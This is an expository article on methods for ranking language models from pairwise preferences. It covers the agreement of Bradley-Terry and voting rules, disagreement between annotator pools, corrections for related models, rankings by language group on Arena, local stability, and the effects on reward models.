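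*DashArena* (2026), a benchmark for building interactive data dashboards, ranks eight language models using 3,325 preferences from an automated judge. Bradley-Terry, Thurstone-Mosteller and average win rates produce the same order. Giving every topic equal weight swaps only two models, whose scores were already too close to separate.

### Seventy-two ranking methods

*Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues, 2026) compares 72 ranking methods, including Bradley-Terry, Plackett-Luce and many voting rules. Twenty language models attempted 30 questions from each of four mathematics competitions, 80 times per question. The paper compares each method's ranking of the models with their ranking by average accuracy. The table gives Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

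| Competition | Average agreement | Lowest agreement | Methods with the same order, out of 71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 20 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 19 |
| HMMT 2025 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 34 |
| BrUMO 2025 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 26 |

The data leave the methods little to disagree about. A model wins a comparison when it solves a question that the other model gets wrong. Let $R_{imn}$ be 1 if model $i$ solves question $m$ on attempt $n$ and 0 otherwise, and let $W_{ij}$ be the number of times $i$ beats $j$. Then

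$$W_{ij}-W_{ji}=\sum_{m,n}\left(R_{imn}-R_{jmn}\right)$$

The right side is the difference in the two models' total correct answers, so the more accurate model wins every head-to-head contest and majorities can't form a cycle. The largest deviations came from a few voting rules, such as versions of minimax (which ranks each model by its worst defeat), and from methods that weight questions by difficulty.

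Rankings were less reliable when each model had only one attempt per question. The best method's agreement with the full accuracy order fell to between 0.78 and 0.86, depending on the competition. Hariri and colleagues also tried adding each model's "greedy" answer, which it produces by always choosing the most likely next word. This improved agreement on three competitions but reduced it on HMMT, the hardest. With all four competitions pooled, adding the greedy answers lowered agreement from 0.87 to 0.79, because ranking the models by greedy answers gives a somewhat different order.

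*Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) compared Bradley-Terry, the Borda count and Rank Centrality on simulated data with a known true order. (Rank Centrality ranks items by how often they are visited by a random walk that tends to move from losers to winners.) With 50 items, the three methods had nearly identical accuracy. Accuracy depended far more on how consistent the comparisons were, measured by how rarely they formed cycles. The amount of data also mattered. At a middling level of consistency, two independent rankings had a Kendall's tau of about 0.55 with 20 items and 0.79 with 100, because each item in the larger set took part in more comparisons.

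The simulation is weaker evidence that the methods agree than it seems. It compared every pair once, so Bradley-Terry and the Borda count had to give the same order. Its data also came from a Bradley-Terry model, which has one true order and no conflicting preferences. Real comparisons can be less consistent. Three small language models judged which homeless households or emergency patients should have priority. As the number of cases grew, cycles (A beats B, B beats C, but C beats A) stayed about equally common, whereas they become rarer in the simulated model.

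### How reversals cancel

Arena's voters and human annotators have conflicting preferences. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) measured how much these conflicts affect the order of models. In the MultiPref data set, two crowdworkers and two experts judged each of 10,461 comparisons between responses from six models. On 2,885 of these, the crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the experts. Within this subset, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time, and their labels differed 23.6% of the time when ties are included. In MT-Bench, a second data set, the benchmark's authors and recruited experts chose opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 similar items. Yet in both data sets, the two groups ranked the six models in the same order.

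Two pools can disagree on many prompts and still rank two models in the same order. Suppose one pool prefers model X to model Y on 600 of 1,000 prompts, and a second pool reverses 92 of the 1,000 judgments, 50 from X to Y and 42 from Y to X. X then wins 592 prompts, so its win rate falls by only 0.8 percentage points even though the winner changed on 9.2% of prompts. If all 92 reversals had gone against X, it would still have won 508. But if X had started with 520 wins, a net loss of 21 would have put Y ahead.

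Adding prompts helps random reversals cancel out, but not systematic differences, such as those that would arise if experts consistently cared more about accuracy. In MultiPref, switching pools changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 points. The gaps between adjacent models, from first place to last, were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points. Jha estimates that the closest pair had a 38% chance of swapping, so it was partly luck that the order stayed the same.

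Adding models to the same range of win rates narrows the gaps between them. Jha calculates that if the models are evenly spaced, switching pools has a 28% chance of moving at least one of them in a ranking of six, 86% in a ranking of ten and 99.97% in a ranking of 20. Resampling the MultiPref items also gave 28%, which Jha takes as support for the calculation. But the six MultiPref models aren't evenly spaced, and using their actual gaps in the same formula gives about 62%.

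A change in rank may also be trivial. With 20 evenly spaced models, Jha's assumptions imply that about 13 of the 190 pairs would switch order, nearly all of them pairs of closely ranked models.

Real leaderboards can be very crowded. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, report that in May 2026 only 50 points separated the first and fiftieth models on Arena. On Arena's scale, a gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, so the top model would beat the fiftieth about 57% of the time. (Moondra and colleagues say 53%, which corresponds to a gap of about 21 points.)

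### The same order with different gaps

An aggregation model can also rank language models correctly but misestimate the gaps between them. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, examined 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models. Excluding ties, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their direct contests, but their results against shared opponents implied only 60.3%. A likely reason is that related models write similar answers, so voters compare them on the few details that differ.

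Bakshi and colleagues therefore add a multiplier to the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$\log\frac{P(i\succ j)}{P(j\succ i)}=k_{ij}\,(s_i-s_j)$$

Here $s_i$ is model $i$'s score, and the multiplier $k_{ij}$ is 1 for unrelated models. Its estimated value is 1.37 for versions of the same model, 1.26 for different sizes from the same generation, and 1.12 for other models from the same company. A multiplier of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 70% to 76%.

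This correction hardly affects the leaderboard. In a version that also accounts for ties, models move by an average of 2.2 points and no related models swap places, because about 89% of the votes are between unrelated models. The correction matters more to a company that wants to know whether its new model beats the old one.

### Opposing votes and language groups

Moondra and colleagues argue that Arena's single ranking hides disagreement between groups of users. In a data set with about 89,000 decisive votes on 52 models, they found that 72% of the votes cancel out, meaning that each can be matched with an opposite vote on the same pair of models. This figure alone doesn't show that users have different preferences, because noisy votes from users with the same preferences could also produce it. For example, if the better model won 64 of every 100 votes, the 36 votes for the other model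 would cancel 36 of those 64, so 72 of the 100 would cancel out.

Separate rankings for language families are more informative. The top five models overall each move by an average of 5 to 14 places in these rankings, and Grok-4 falls to last place among users of Afro-Asiatic languages. Some of this movement probably reflects real differences in how well models handle each language. But Moondra and colleagues fitted rankings to groups with as few as 50 votes, so chance could produce large moves in the smallest groups.

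Moondra and colleagues also selected five rankings that together "cover" 96% of votes, compared with 21% for the global ranking. A vote counts as covered if at least one ranking gives its winner a high enough probability. This test is very generous because the ranking is chosen after the vote is known. With large enough gaps between scores, any ranking and its reverse would cover every vote, even if people had voted at random. They also tested the rankings on votes they had used to fit them, which gave the rankings an advantage. Predicting new votes from each user's language and task would be a better test.

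### A top three that fails 40% of users

Haghtalab and colleagues raise a different problem, which remains even if every method gives the same order. Suppose 60% of users rank six models a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40% rank them in reverse. In a second population, ten equally large groups have these rankings:

| Groups 1–5 | Groups 6–10 |
|---|---|
| a, b, c, f, d, e | a, d, e, f, c, b |
| c, b, d, f, e, a | a, d, e, f, b, c |
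| c, d, a, f, b, e | b, c, e, f, a, d |
| a, e, b, f, d, c | b, c, e, f, d, a |
| b, e, d, f, a, c | a, c, d, f, e, b |

In both populations, every pair splits 60 to 40 in favor of the model that comes first in the alphabet. Bradley-Terry, the Borda count and head-to-head majorities therefore all rank the models a, b, c, d, e, f.

Suppose users try only the top three models. In the second population, every user finds their favorite, because it is a, b or c. In the first population, 40% of users like those three models least. Replacing c with f in third place would give every user in that population their favorite. The first-choice rule would rank f second, but pairwise votes pooled across users don't determine first choices.

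To detect such cases, Haghtalab and colleagues use a condition called local stability. A ranking violates it if, for some $k$, more than $1/k$ of users prefer the same model outside the top $k$ to every model inside it. The first population's top two, a and b, pass because the 40% who prefer f are less than half of users. The top three fail because 40% is more than a third.

The researchers then built a simulation from Arena data. They took the 20 highest-ranked models and the 20 largest prompt categories, and fitted a Bradley-Terry ranking to each category. They assigned each simulated user to one category and drew the user's ranking from a Mallows model centered on that category's ranking. When users' rankings stayed close to their category's, the overall Bradley-Terry ranking violated local stability for the top four and top five models. With more scatter, only the top five violated it,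 and with the most scatter there were no violations. Two new ranking methods satisfied local stability in every case.

These violations suggest that the problem could occur on a real leaderboard, but the simulation doesn't show how many people it affects. It treats the categories as separate groups of users, although one person may ask about both code and poetry. Sampling error in the category rankings would also look like disagreement.

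The new methods also need much more information from each user. They choose each comparison based on earlier answers, so Haghtalab and colleagues couldn't apply them to Arena's existing votes. One run of one method used 39,080 simulated users, with a median of 24 comparisons each. That method's proven bound allows violations at least 64 times as large as the condition permits, which is too loose to guarantee anything for 20 models. The evidence for these methods therefore comes from the simulations.

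### Why a stable order doesn't mean stable rewards

A leaderboard score averages a model's results over many prompts, while a reward model scores each response to a particular prompt. Reversals on different prompts can offset each other in the average, but the trained model still has to answer each of those prompts.

Suppose 75% of one pool prefers response A to response B, and 75% of another pool prefers B. Bradley-Terry gives A three times B's strength for the first pool and a third of it for the second. With a uniform reference policy and a penalty weight $\beta$ of 0.2, the policy chooses A with probability 99.6% after training on the first pool's answers and 0.4% after training on the second's. A similar reversal could happen on 92 of the 1,000 prompts in the earlier example, while model X's win rate changed by less than a point.

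Real reward models use the same parameters for every prompt, so they also average out some random reversals. Systematic differences between pools are harder to average out, and a reward model may learn them. Jha expects the choice of pool to affect reward models but didn't train any. Jha tested three language models as judges on MultiPref, and all three agreed with the crowdworkers 4 to 7 percentage points more often than with the experts. The choice of pool can therefore affect how accurate an automated judge appears, even when it doesn't affect the leaderboard.

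The gaps between rewards may be wrong as well. Two responses from the same language model are often near-copies, and Bakshi and colleagues suggest that Bradley-Terry may understate the reward gap between them. Using human comparisons of summaries, they estimated that the gap for such pairs should be multiplied by 1.17. If the fitted gap is 0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.5, this correction would raise the better response's probability from 73% to 76%. The change is small, and the evidence for it is uncertain because the effect wasn't clear in the data set's training portion alone.
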